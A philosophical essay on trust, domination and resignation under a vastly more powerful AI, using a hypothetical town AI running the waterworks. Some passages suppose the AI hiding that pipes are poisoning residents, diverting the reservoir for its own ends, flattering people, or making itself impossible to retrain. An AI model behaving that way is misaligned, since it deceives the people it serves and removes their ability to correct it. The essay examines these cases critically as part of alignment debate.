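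Viehoff's main argument for the wider concept is that if nobody can trust an AI, nobody can distrust it either. When a resident says that she distrusts the town's new system, the company that sold it can tell her that she has made a category mistake and can only decline to rely on it. Viehoff thinks that people need the anger and suspicion that come with distrust, because large companies sell technology that is hard to understand and sometimes hard to avoid. He also suggests that open distrust of a product could push its designers to improve it. The pressure would be similar to that of what philosophers call *therapeutic trust*, as when parents trust a teenager a little more than she deserves in the hope that she will live up to it.

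This argument shows that the narrower concept has a drawback, but it may be a small one. Even if nobody can distrust software, people can distrust the company behind it, and the company is the party that can respond. Viehoff admits that the balance of risks is partly empirical, and he cites a study suggesting that ordinary people are more likely to trust an untrustworthy AI than an untrustworthy person, which makes misplaced trust look like the bigger danger. Distrust also loses most of its use when the AI is overwhelmingly more powerful. If trusting means not questioning, then distrusting means continually checking, and Viehoff observes that people who can't check often just feel anxious.

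### A separate notion for machines

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, defend the phrase "trustworthy AI" against Metzinger's charge that it is nonsense. They first argue that the phrase serves to cover ethical matters that a system's test scores leave out. For example, a program that detects skin cancer may match dermatologists in tests and still do significantly worse on dark skin. Its designers may be unable to explain a particular diagnosis, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a wrong one.

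On one view, trust in people and trust in AI are two notions with a common core. Both require reliability plus something that gives some assurance to people taking a risk. Someone climbing a rickety ladder relies on the grip of the colleague holding it, but is also assured by the colleague's moral obligation not to let go on purpose. With an AI, the assurance comes from fairness, transparency, respect for people's autonomy and human oversight. None of these requires the system to have motives, so Metzinger's objection doesn't apply.

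One might object that this is no longer trust, and that it would be simpler to demand ethical standards of anything people rely on. Zanotti and colleagues reply that reliance doesn't capture risk and vulnerability, but one of their own examples of reliance is a seat belt, which people wear because they might crash. Their better reply is that if ethics became part of reliability, people might leave ethical problems to engineers, as though better design could solve them all.

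The assurance they describe may not be available with a very powerful AI. They assume that current systems have no motives and set aside future machines with intentions and free will, which they say would arguably be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Part of the assurance also comes from human oversight, which the town has lost.

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024), by Arianna Manzini and colleagues, considers more agent-like systems. It argues that trust in an AI assistant is justified when the assistant is competent and aligned with its user's interests, and it also considers when trust in the companies that develop assistants is justified. Alignment has much the same role as goodwill in Baier's account, but a system could be aligned without feeling anything. Neither condition limits a system's power, so a system could in principle meet both and still be far more powerful than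 its users. However, Manzini and colleagues want evidence from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and governance by third parties, and the last two matter only while developers and regulators can still influence the system.

### Trust between unequals

Baier thought moral philosophers had neglected most kinds of trust because they took contracts as their model. Two people who sign a contract agree on exactly what each owes the other and what happens if either fails, so neither runs much risk. But people need roughly equal power to enforce a contract. For much of history a wife's property and labour belonged to her husband, so she had little to bargain with.

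Most trust isn't contractual, even between equals. Baier lets the municipal plumber into her basement without making him promise not to plant explosives there. She also couldn't list the methods he may use to clear the drain, because she isn't a plumber. She calls trust in a contract "a limit case of trust", in which people take smaller risks for smaller benefits. Even keeping a promise takes judgement. If a friend left his suddenly ill mother to look after herself because he had promised to help Baier move house, Baier would accept no more promises from him.

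For the same reasons, a contract with a far more capable AI would be a poor safeguard. The council couldn't think of everything to forbid, judge the AI's methods or enforce the penalties. If all trust were contractual, an overwhelming power asymmetry would rule it out. But Baier argues that trust can exist without contracts, and her clearest evidence is the trust of infants.

An infant can't look after anything it cares about without its parents' help or against their will, and it hasn't agreed to anything. Such total dependence doesn't guarantee trust, but nearly all surviving infants show some by taking the food that adults offer. Baier thinks this trust must be innate, because a newborn that treated milk as poison would starve. Innate trust also helps to explain how people come to trust at all, since trust is much easier to keep up than to start. Nguyen gives a similar example. His toddler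 eats whatever he hands over without hesitating, and apparently without considering whether Nguyen is benevolent.

Older children can have reasons for their trust. The best reason, according to Baier, is that parent and child care about the same good. If a mother cares about her daughter's health, she would harm something she herself values by harming it. Love is the best reason to expect this shared concern, but there are others. A girl who thinks her parents love her sister more may still know that pride, or a wish to carry on the family name, will make them look after her health and schooling. Parent and child can disagree about how to look after these things, which is why the parent needs discretion. A parent who knew that the child would die within ten years would have the same responsibility for as long as they both lived, so the responsibility doesn't depend on getting something back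 later.

If Baier is right, people can trust an AI that isn't their equal if it cares about some of the things they care about. The townspeople could do without the power to sue or dismiss their AI if it saw an outbreak of typhoid as bad in itself, and not only because somebody might retrain it afterward.

### Parents and God

Religious believers also trust someone incomparably stronger than themselves, but Baier thinks that centuries of theology about this trust are of very little help in understanding trust between people. God, as most believers conceive of him, can be offended but not harmed. Parents are vulnerable to harm, and their infant has a little power over them from the start. This power grows as the child does, and the parents may end up depending on her when they become frail. So even at its most unequal, the relation involves some mutual vulnerability. Baier suspects that adult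 faith in God is partly left over from infancy. She also blames this faith for giving trust a bad name among modern philosophers, who came to see trust as a weakness that people should replace with vigilance and self-reliance.

At present, people's relation to AI is more like that of parents to a child, since they make and correct systems that are growing more capable. But children usually end up only about as capable as their parents. The town under its AI is more like an elderly couple whose daughter keeps the keys and manages the money. Even that couple are safer than the town, because they have known their daughter for decades, neighbours or a court could step in if she robbed them, and she will grow old herself. An overwhelmingly more powerful AI would resemble God in how vulnerable people were to it.

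AI also differs from God in a way that makes trust harder to justify. Believers commonly take God to be good by nature, but people make AI through a process that could go wrong without their noticing.

A defender of trust could reply that a powerful party can still be vulnerable. Parents are far stronger than their baby, but they suffer when it falls ill because they love it. Similarly, an AI that cared about the townspeople's health would have something to lose if they fell ill, however strong it was. This seems correct, and it follows from Baier's idea of a common good. But it doesn't give the townspeople any power over the AI. It also can't be their reason for trusting the AI, because the AI is vulnerable in this way only if it cares about them, and whether it does is what they need to find out.

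The child's growth may matter more than the parents' vulnerability. In *Trust*, her 1991 Tanner Lectures, Baier says that to trust someone is "to delay the accounting for a while", waiting to see how they have used their discretion. For harsh parents the accounting may take twenty years, but it comes when the child is old enough to judge them. A town whose people never come to understand their AI may never get an accounting. An AI could help by teaching people to judge its results, keeping their old skills alive and handing back some of the decisions, as good parents do. An AI that left people as helpless as it found them would be much less like a parent, however kindly it treated them.

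### A test for trust

Kind treatment is a poor guide in any case. In the Tanner Lectures Baier mentions firms that exploit their workers behind a show of fatherly concern, and she notes that the friendly feeling can hide the exploitation for a long time. Trust between unequals can be perfectly real and still be bad. To tell good cases from bad ones, Baier had proposed what she called an *expressibility test*. It has four steps:

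1. Identify what each side relies on in the other to keep the relationship going. This means states of mind, such as love, fear, ignorance or professional pride, and not the services that each provides.
2. Suppose that each side learns what the other is relying on.
3. Ask whether this knowledge would tend to weaken the state of mind in question.
4. If it would, the trust is to that extent morally corrupt. If the state of mind would survive or grow stronger, the trust passes.

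Baier's main example is a husband who leaves the care of the children to his wife. Suppose he counts on her fear that she will lose the children and her income if she displeases him. Once she realises this, she will look for ways to use her discretion to protect herself. Or suppose the wife quietly ignores his wishes, counting on her charm and his gullibility. When he finds out, he will become less gullible. Both marriages fail the test, but a marriage in which each counts on the other's love for the children passes, because neither has anything to fear from the other knowing it.

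Trust can fail Baier's test of decency and still be prudent. A husband who frightens his wife may be sensible to expect her to do as he wants, at least until she finds a way out. Baier also doesn't condemn every use of fear and ignorance. People trust strangers not to rob them partly because robbers fear the police, and they trust the security services while knowing that much of the work has to stay secret. Whether such trust passes the test depends on how people would react to learning that it relies on fear or ignorance, and that varies from case to case.

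### Trained deference and human ignorance

People who rely on an AI to accept correction depend on a disposition that developers trained into it. Whether this reliance passes Baier's test depends on what underlies the disposition.

If the system defers to avoid retraining, it is in the position of the frightened wife. Learning that people count on this motive would give it a reason to make itself impossible to retrain. If it defers because it hasn't realised that it could do otherwise, the arrangement also fails, because a more capable system is likely to realise this. But a system that wants people to come to no harm, and accepts that its own judgement may have gone wrong in ways it can't detect, can know exactly what people are relying on and still defer. It may even defer more readily once it learns how much depends on its deference.

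Baier didn't mean that couples should actually tell each other everything, but with AI the disclosure may happen whether or not anyone plans it. Developers publish accounts of how they train their systems, and later systems learn from published text. An arrangement that works only while the system doesn't know about it probably won't last.

Baier's test also applies to what the AI relies on. Some of the town AI's reliance on people's ignorance is harmless. Most residents don't know which valve does what, and the AI counts on them not to meddle. If they learned this, they would probably agree that they shouldn't. But suppose the AI discovers that old pipes are slowly poisoning the upper streets, and it conceals this because the residents would panic and go back to the salty borehole. The AI may be acting entirely out of concern for them, but the relation still fails the test, because the AI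 could no longer rely on their ignorance once they learned what it was doing. An expectation of goodwill alone would miss this failure.

Suppose, finally, that the AI relies on the townspeople having forgotten how to run a waterworks. On learning this, people with some pride would start relearning, if they still could. Baier assumed that a wife who discovers her husband's hold over her has some room to act. But if the AI were overwhelmingly more powerful than the residents, they could learn everything, be furious, and go on drinking its water. The arrangement would continue without their trust. A sufficiently powerful AI might not need anything from people, and then it would have no reliance on them to disclose. So Baier's test is most useful while the AI still depends on people for something, such as their permission to keep running.

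### Manipulation

Nguyen thinks that an unquestioning attitude is both a strength and a weakness. It can look more like a weakness than a form of trust, because it makes people easier to deceive. But he compares it to a country opening its borders to another, which makes travel quick because nobody is checking. He also warns of a new kind of gullibility, in which people build every new technology into their lives without considering who might alter it. Google could change how its search engine ranks pages, for example, and users who let the rankings guide their attention might never notice.

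Nguyen can reply that people with limited time and attention have to stop questioning some things, and should start questioning them again if the evidence is strong enough. This reply works well for climbing ropes. He describes how climbers learn to trust their gear by repeatedly climbing a little above their last anchor and jumping off, until falling bores them. A rope can't deliberately win their trust, but an AI that wanted the town to stop checking could supply perfect water until the inspectors lost interest. The evidence that should revive their doubts might also reach them only through the AI.

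Baier's test offers some protection, because a manipulator depends on people not noticing what he is doing and so fails it. The town could combine both ideas and stop questioning its AI only after satisfying itself that the relation would survive full disclosure. But somebody has to find out what the AI is really relying on, and a skilled manipulator would give a false answer that passes. People can use Baier's test to judge a relation once they know the facts, but it doesn't help them discover those facts.

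Baier also worried that inspection could damage healthy trust. She calls trust a "fragile plant" that may not survive having its roots examined, and suggests that it may be wiser to apply the test only where some distrust already exists. That advice is sensible for a marriage but much riskier for a town that will soon be unable to correct its AI, because people who wait for signs of trouble may wait too long.

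### Trust without pride

Baier herself pointed out another gap in the test. She assumes that most people who discover that someone is counting on their fear or servility will resent it and change. That reaction takes some pride, and if people normally lacked it, she says, "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust may pass". For example, a wife might be so servile that she is pleased to learn that her husband relies on her servility. The discovery doesn't weaken the relationship, so the marriage passes the test, although it is the sort Baier wanted to condemn.

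Developers could deliberately train an AI to have this psychology. If a system has no concern for its own standing, it will defer just as readily after learning that people count on its deference. This stability could be an advantage for safety. One could also argue that the arrangement wrongs nobody, because deference cannot harm a system with no pride and no interests of its own. That may be true of some systems, but we cannot infer it from a system's apparent contentment if training would have made the system appear content either way.

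Baier hints at a better answer when she suggests that relying on someone's fear or ignorance may be especially offensive if you deliberately caused it. People applying her test could also ask who produced the quality that one side relies on, and for whose benefit. They couldn't condemn all deliberate shaping of character, because parents shape their children's characters too. But good parents want their children to be able to judge them eventually, whereas a developer who trained away a system's capacity to object would prevent it from ever judging the developer.

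People can also lose their pride. Suppose the townspeople's grandchildren learn that the AI relies on their not knowing how to run a waterworks, and they don't mind, because nobody they know has ever wanted to run one. Their grandparents would have minded, so the relation passes the test with one generation after failing it with another, although the AI has behaved the same way throughout. Baier conceded that her test had little to offer on trust between generations. To keep the test useful, the town would have to raise children who still objected to being kept ignorant, and teach them enough about water to act on that objection.

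## The case that overwhelming power leaves only dependence or resignation

People who object to an arrangement can change it only if the other party needs something from them or has reason to fear them. Some political scientists think trust also rests on need and fear, so that a weaker party can reasonably trust a stronger one as long as the stronger one has reasons of its own to behave well. Once those reasons disappear, the weaker party still depends on the stronger one but has no grounds for trusting it. If resistance is also hopeless, the weaker party can only resign itself to the arrangement.

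### Why the powerful keep their word

The premise comes from Hardin's account of trust. On this account, the council trusts its engineer because she wants to keep her job and therefore considers the town's interests. Suppose she inherits a fortune and decides to move abroad for good. She may be as careful as ever on her last day, but her interest in the relationship no longer gives the council a reason to expect that care.

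The political scientist Henry Farrell argues in *Absolute power can be a terrible weakness* that people with absolute power have "no incentive to behave trustworthily to anyone", because they can break any promise with impunity. Nobody therefore has a reason to trust them. Their threats also lose some of their force, because people who give in can't be sure that the abuse will stop there.

The argument about absolute power doesn't depend on Hardin's account being about trust, though one could object that it never was. The philosopher Becker held that trust of this sort comes down to knowledge and power. Farrell replied in 2004 that people often have power over others, or know what is in their interests, without trusting them. Whoever is right, if the town can no longer count on its AI's interests, it has lost a reason to rely on the AI, whether or not that reliance was trust.

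Human rulers never quite achieve impunity. David Hume pointed out that a tyrant is a single man with limited strength, so he needs other people to obey him willingly. Hardin quotes a lawyer who makes the same point about states: no state could make everybody obey at gunpoint, because it would have too few soldiers and policemen, and "they would have to sleep sooner or later". This is why Farrell calls absolute power a weakness. A king who refuses to be bound by his promises frightens away the allies he needs. But Farrell was writing about human politics, and his reason for thinking that tyrants are vulnerable doesn't apply to an AI that ran its own power stations, factories and patrols, because it would need neither allies nor sleep.

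### A repeated game

Some simple game theory shows how much depends on each of the stronger party's reasons. Suppose the town and its AI deal with each other every year. In any year the AI can keep faith, or it can betray the town by diverting the reservoir to cool its own computers, which ends the relationship. Four quantities matter:

- *g* is what the AI gains from the betrayal.
- *s* is the sanction it expects, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it.
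- *v* is what the relationship is worth to the AI each year.
- *d*, the discount factor, is the weight the AI gives to next year's benefits compared with this year's. If *d* is 0.9, a benefit counts for 90% as much if it comes a year later and 81% as much if it comes two years later.

An AI that betrays the town suffers *s* and also loses *v* in every later year. Those lost years are worth *dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* and so on, which adds up to *dv*/(1 − *d*). A purely self-interested AI therefore keeps faith if

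*g* ≤ *s* + *dv*/(1 − *d*).

Let *g* be 10, *s* be 5, *v* be 2 and *d* be 0.9. The future of the relationship is then worth 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 18 to the AI, and adding the sanction gives 23. Betrayal would gain it only 10, so it does not betray the town. If the town can no longer punish the AI and becomes almost useless to it, *s* falls to 0 and *v* to 0.1. The total is then 0.9, which is less than the 10 it would gain, so the AI takes the reservoir.

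So far the AI has nothing against betrayal as such. Let *m* stand for its own aversion to betraying the town, measured on the same scale. It then keeps faith if

*g* ≤ *s* + *dv*/(1 − *d*) + *m*.

| The town's position | *s* | *v* | Sanction plus future value | Smallest *m* that prevents betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can punish, and is useful | 5 | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| Can't punish, but is useful | 0 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
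| Can punish, but is nearly useless | 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Can't punish, and is nearly useless | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.1 |

With these numbers, the town is still protected if it loses only its power to punish, but not if it loses only its usefulness. A heavier sanction would change that. In the last row, protection depends almost entirely on *m*, and if *s* and *v* both fall to zero, *m* must be at least as large as *g*. But *g* may rise above 10, since an AI that finds more uses for water gains more by taking it. To protect the town permanently, *m* has to exceed the largest value *g* ever reaches.

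Patience could prevent the betrayal. An AI that expects to run for centuries might have a discount factor very close to 1, and at 0.991 even a *v* of 0.1 makes the future worth about 11, which is enough. But patience also magnifies losses. If the AI loses slightly more than it gains by supplying the town, making *v* −0.1, a discount factor of 0.99 makes the future worth −9.9, and *m* would have to be at least 19.9.

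Reputation might also keep *v* up. If the AI deals with other powerful AIs that would refuse to work with a system that had robbed a town, good relations with the town are worth something even if the town itself is useless. This works only if the other AIs find out about the robbery and think that how an AI treats helpless people predicts how it will treat powerful AIs, which they might well not think.

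A self-interested AI that expected to stop needing the town would have no reason to betray it early, because it would benefit from behaving well until then. A council that also expected the AI's need to end should therefore leave the arrangement, or change its terms, while it can still impose a sanction.

### How people could stop being needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose their usefulness without anybody planning it. They argue that economies and states have served human interests partly because they couldn't run without people. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, competition will push firms and governments to use it, and they will need people less. A government that raises most of its revenue by taxing AI companies, for instance,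 has less reason to listen to its citizens.

In the game, this would lower *s* along with *v*, because people's labour is also one of their main sanctions. A strike doesn't hurt an employer who has no use for the strikers, and soldiers can't refuse to fire on a crowd if machines have replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to influence the government and make it harder for voters to change course.

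Unlike in the town's situation, nobody has to betray anybody here. The stronger party is a whole set of institutions, and each AI system in it may be doing exactly what its owner asks. A system with a strong aversion to betraying its user could still help that user do without a thousand employees. So *m* might have to include concern for people other than the user, or belong to the institutions as well as the software.

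Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a forecast based on history and economic reasoning, and it could be wrong in several ways. People might keep owning most of the wealth, or vote for safeguards before their votes lose influence. Still, it shows that the change from the first row of the table to the last could happen through many decisions that each looked sensible at the time.

### Power as the other party's dependence

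The sociologist Richard Emerson described what the town loses in more general terms. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he wrote that "power resides implicitly in the other's dependency". He defined one party's power over another as the amount of resistance it could overcome, and held that this equals the other's dependence. Dependence increases with how much someone wants a thing and decreases with how easily they can get it elsewhere. Power is therefore a feature of a relation, not of a person. The engineer might have great power over a town with no other engineer, but none over her landlord.

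There are always two such dependences, one in each direction. The AI's power over the town equals the town's dependence on the AI, and the town's power over the AI equals the AI's dependence on the town. Two parties who depend heavily on each other are balanced, but each still has a great deal of power over the other. The danger comes from the difference between the two dependences. Emerson thought that a large difference was unstable, because it tempts the stronger party to use its advantage and so gives the weaker party a reason to change the relation. In his scheme, exactly four changes can move it back toward balance. Applied to the town, they are:

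1. The townspeople come to want less of what the AI provides.
2. They find another source, such as a second borehole or a competing AI.
3. The AI comes to want more of what they provide. Emerson thought people usually achieve this by giving the stronger party status, since prestige costs little to give and many people value it highly.
4. The AI loses its other sources of what they provide, typically because the weaker parties unite, as workers do in a trade union.

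None of these seems likely to work once the AI is overwhelmingly more powerful. People can't want much less water. They would have had to dig the second borehole, or join with other towns, while they still had the means. Praise and medals would influence the AI only if its training had made it care about them.

When balancing fails, the weaker party can still turn to what Emerson called *cost reduction*, changing its own values so that obeying hurts less. He suggested that this might explain how members of low castes lose their freedom submissively and "painlessly", and why some victims identify with their aggressor. The relation stays unequal, so the weaker party is still exposed to the next demand. Cost reduction resembles resignation, but a resigned person still minds what is happening, and cost reduction can remove even that objection, as it does for the grandchildren who don't care that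 they can't run a waterworks.

Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, apply Emerson's theory to AI systems that remember their users. Friends forget most of what they have said to each other, which limits how far either can use the past against the other, but an AI system can keep everything. In one scenario, a customer disputes a decision such as a refused loan, and the AI's provider answers with archived conversations that she has no copy of. Dorri and Zwick argue that the imbalance exists even if the system is benevolent and never exploits it, because a user may censor herself if she knows the system remembers everything. They haven't tested their propositions, and the firm providing the AI gains most of this power. But the example shows how people could lose some of their ability to challenge a system well before it became overwhelmingly powerful.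 If the town's AI keeps the only record of who received water and when, the upper streets will find it hard to prove that they went short.

### Confidence without a choice

Luhmann's view that trust needs a choice leads to a similar conclusion. Parents who hire a babysitter could have stayed at home, so they will regret their decision if the evening goes badly. Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, contrasts trust with *confidence*, in which people don't consider any alternative. They leave the house every morning assuming that cars won't swerve into them. If one does, they blame the driver or bad luck, not their own decision to go out. Luhmann calls the possible harm a *risk* when it depends on what someone chose to do, and a *danger* when it doesn't.

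Trust can turn into confidence if people stop believing they have a choice. In Luhmann's example, elections allow citizens to trust politicians as well as have confidence in them, but that trust reverts to "mere confidence" if people come to think they can't influence politics by voting. He says the difference depends on how people see their situation. The same visit to a doctor can seem like a risky choice to one patient and unavoidable to another.

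On this view, the townspeople who voted to install the AI took a risk and could therefore trust it. Their grandchildren never made that decision and can't reverse it, so for them a failure of the water supply is a danger, like a drought. Two people could drink the same water on the same day, one trusting the AI and the other merely confident in it.

Luhmann's argument supports the claim that overwhelming power rules out trust, but it also shows that dependence and resignation aren't the only alternatives. The grandchildren may fully expect good water and never think about it. Their attitude is closer to the unquestioning one that Nguyen calls trust. It isn't resignation, because they have never thought of resisting. Whether this is comforting depends on why they are confident. People can be confident because things have gone well for decades, or because, as Luhmann says of confidence in general,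 they do "not know what else to do".

Baier's example of infants who trust parents they never chose is a problem for this account. Luhmann can call the infants' attitude confidence, but then the disagreement is partly about words. A child whose parents neglect her may feel betrayed even though she doesn't feel that she made a bad decision, and on most philosophical accounts that sense of betrayal makes the relation one of trust. So having no choice rules out trust in Luhmann's sense, but not in the sense that involves goodwill.

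### How people respond to power over them

The argument so far concerns what people have reason to expect, but the evidence suggests that they often trust the powerful more than this argument justifies. Schilke, Reimann and Cook (2015), in *Power Decreases Trust in Social Exchange*, ran experiments that varied how much participants depended on an exchange partner. If people reasoned as Hardin's account suggests, those with less power would trust a partner with good alternatives less, because they would expect that partner to care little about the relationship. Instead, participants with less power saw their negotiating partners as more trustworthy than powerful participants did, and they handed over more money in an investment game, according to Stanford News' *The less powerful are more generous with trust than the powerful* (2015).

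Schilke and colleagues explain this by *motivated cognition*, meaning that people's wishes influence their beliefs. Having little power made participants more hopeful, so they saw their partners as more benevolent and trusted them more. Participants could hold back their money in the games, so the experiments don't show how people would respond to a party they could neither refuse nor leave. But they suggest that a growing imbalance of power might increase trust while giving people less reason for it. The researchers also propose, but haven't tested, that people trust a powerful partner more if the partner seems socially close. If that is right, people might trust an AI that talks to them every day in a friendly voice more than its power would justify.

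Other people give up. Draper and Turow's idea of digital resignation grew out of a survey that tried to separate resignation from indifference. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) questioned 1,506 American adult internet users. They counted respondents as resigned if they agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little. About 58% did. Draper and Turow later blamed this feeling on corporate practices such as obscuring what a company does with jargon and using the name "privacy policy" for a document that explains how the company will use people's data.

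No comparably direct measure seems to exist for resignation to AI, but surveys have asked about both use and trust. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. So roughly a fifth or more of respondents used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, trust had fallen while use had risen.

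These figures show that people can use AI without trusting it, but not that those who do are resigned. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipe ideas doesn't need to trust it, and a programmer may distrust its code and test every line. They would be resigned only if they objected to AI's influence and thought objecting was useless, so the two questions about marketers are a better model for future surveys.

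Behaviour is even weaker evidence of trust than answers to a survey. *As if trust* (MacKenzie and Moore, 2024) describes a man called Albert who hears that a job will take another two weeks. He doesn't have enough grounds to trust the people who say so, but he acts as if he did. MacKenzie and Moore think much of what looks like trust is like this. A count of AI's users would include people who trust it, people like Albert, and people who feel they have no choice.

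Some people who build AI also feel resignation. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an unnamed employee of a large AI company who expected superintelligence to take permanent control of humanity. "It's not my preferred outcome", he told her, but he didn't think anyone could stop superintelligence now, and he couldn't see any other future once it arrived. He still thought this was much better than everyone dying, which he feared most. He sounded to Teslo as though somebody else had already settled the matter.

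Teslo chose this one anonymous remark because it struck her, three weeks after she moved to San Francisco. She reports that such views are not unusual there, but her essay can't establish how common they are. She also grants that being close to a technology doesn't make people much better at predicting its effects on society. The remark is interesting because of the speaker's position. The German students who felt that AI was coming whatever they did had almost no influence over it. An employee of a leading company has a little more, and if enough of his colleagues share his belief, they may help to make it true. He was also resigned to a power that doesn't exist yet and that people could still refuse to create.

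### What alignment has to supply

The most direct reply to Hardin and Farrell's argument is that *m* need not be small. Alignment research could be described as trying to supply *m* before *s* and *v* run out. Hardin leaves room for this, since in the passage that InterPARES Trust quotes, he calls the other party's interest in the relationship only "one of the most important and commonplace" reasons for thinking someone trustworthy. People also behave well out of love or conscience, as the parents in Baier's account do.

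The argument may even overstate how much *s* and *v* matter for AI. A human ruler wants things, such as wealth and safety, that other people can provide or threaten. An AI system has whatever motives its training gave it. If it doesn't care about its own future, a threat to switch it off won't deter it, and the town's gratitude won't matter to it. Such a system would behave well or badly because of *m* from the beginning, even while people were much stronger. Retraining would still protect the town, but by correcting the system rather than frightening it.

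However, *m* in the formula could come from concern for the townspeople, commitment to a role, or a trained reluctance to break rules that has nothing to do with people. All three have the same effect in the table, but only concern for the townspeople is goodwill, and a system that is merely reluctant to break rules might harm the town in a way that no rule forbids. So even a large *m* wouldn't settle whether the town could trust its AI or only rely on it.

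Treating *m* as a number also implies that the AI would betray people for a large enough gain. With *m* at 12, it would refuse a gain of 10 but accept one of 15. Most people would hesitate to say they trusted a friend who would betray them for a large enough sum. The loyalty people want from a very powerful party is closer to a refusal to weigh betrayal at all. An AI that refused would still have to decide what counts as betrayal, including whether diverting the reservoir for a week to save a neighbouring town does.

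Developers could instead try to raise *v* by training an AI to want something that only people can give. This would be Emerson's third balancing operation. Suppose the AI wanted the townspeople's approval. It would then depend on them however powerful it became, which would give them some power over it. But it would also have a reason to hide bad news or flatter them. Training it to want their *informed* approval would be better, since deception would then defeat its purpose, but it might still narrow their choices so that they approved of the right things. An aversion to betrayal doesn't create this temptation, because it doesn't require people to give the AI anything.

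This reply shows that overwhelming power doesn't by itself make trust impossible, because an AI with enough goodwill is trustworthy regardless of what the town can do to it. But goodwill is harder for the townspeople to estimate than the interests that matter in Hardin's account. They could estimate the AI's interests by looking at its situation, whereas to estimate its goodwill they have to know what it is like inside.

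### Between trust and resignation

People who can't tell whether the AI has any goodwill might still hope that it does. The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues in *Trust, Hope and Empowerment* (2008) that hope can make it reasonable to trust people beyond what the evidence supports. In therapeutic trust, for example, hopeful parents show an unreliable teenager the person he could be. Hope differs from trust because it doesn't require confidence in someone's goodwill, and from resignation because the hopeful person still treats goodwill as a real possibility and acts accordingly.

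The experiments by Schilke and colleagues give a reason to be careful with this, since hope led the weaker participants to think better of their partners than they had evidence for. McGeer has an answer, because she doesn't think all hope is good. In *The Art of Good Hope* (2004), she criticises *wishful* hope, in which people leave it to outside powers to bring about what they want. People who hope well consider what they can and can't do themselves. Instead of just drinking its water and assuming the best, a town that hoped well might keep the old borehole clear and teach a few children to run the pumps, while hoping just as strongly that its AI cared about it.

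Hope may not influence an AI the way it influences a teenager, who wants his parents' respect or may come to want it. Hope would influence an AI only if the AI already cared what people saw in it, so hope could strengthen existing goodwill but probably couldn't create it. If the AI learned partly from what people wrote about it, their hopes might affect its character during training, which is a reason to express them early.

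The townspeople may also reach a point where they can do nothing at all. McGeer thinks that people can still hope then, by staying interested in the future and ready to act if acting could do some good. From the outside, this would look almost exactly like resignation. The difference would show only if the AI's power turned out to have a gap, such as a valve it couldn't reach or a decision it was willing to hand back. Hopeful people would be looking for such a gap, while resigned people might never try it even if it were in front of them.

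## The case for binding power instead of trusting it

One tradition in political philosophy focuses on whether anything binds the stronger party, rather than on the weaker party's attitudes, such as trust, hope or resignation. Its reason is that people can feel safe under a power that could ruin them tomorrow. For example, a council that can read its engineer's test results and dismiss her doesn't have to decide whether she means well.

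### The kindly master

Philosophers call this tradition *republicanism*, after the Roman republic rather than any modern party, and Philip Pettit has led its revival. Its main example is a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. Republicans say this slave is unfree because his master could interfere at any moment. He would count as free if freedom meant only that nobody gets in your way, which is roughly what Isaiah Berlin called *negative liberty*. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) traces the republican idea to Roman thought, in which the slave was the clearest case of unfreedom "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give them".

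Republicans call the slave's condition *domination*. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) quotes Pettit's definition, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices the other is in a position to make. Some interference doesn't dominate anyone, as when someone locks up an alcoholic's drinks cupboard and he thanks them for it. Domination can also change people's lives without any interference. A slave who expects his master to step in when displeased will arrange his days to please him, and someone with a bad-tempered spouse may flatter them to keep the peace. Pettit calls the remedy *antipower*, a means for the weaker party to hold the stronger one to account.

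The engineer can interfere with every household in town, but she hardly dominates the town while the council can overrule or dismiss her. An overwhelming power asymmetry is close to the extreme case of domination, because a party that nobody can check, punish, refuse or leave can interfere with impunity. Under the definition, such a party dominates others even if it is kind.

### Whether a benevolent superintelligence would dominate

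In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky warned that if computers took control, people might never get it back, and could at best hope that the machines would "keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023) applies Pettit's theory to this prospect in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. Many people who worry about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, try to work out how to make it friendly. Sparrow thinks the main objection would remain if they succeeded, because even a kind owner's pet runs and plays only as long as the owner allows it.

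A friendly AI might ask people what they want and do only that. Sparrow grants that this has some merit, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". He means that the powerful must listen to reason and justify what they do in terms that citizens accept, and that citizens who remain unconvinced must be able to stop them, if necessary by overthrowing them. A superintelligence might listen carefully to everybody, but nobody could force it to keep listening.

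Sparrow argues that even if designers could guarantee that a superintelligence would never want to harm people, it still could if it wanted to, so people would remain subject to its will. They would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design kept it from ever forming the desire. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a system with them would count as an agent. Making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of people's interests. He concludes that a concern for freedom gives people strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

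The best reply to Sparrow's argument is Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), which points out that the argument works just as well against God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow him. People who accept the argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist, but many people hope that he does. Luck also answers the doubt about agency by pointing out that a decent person is still an agent despite being unable to form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun.

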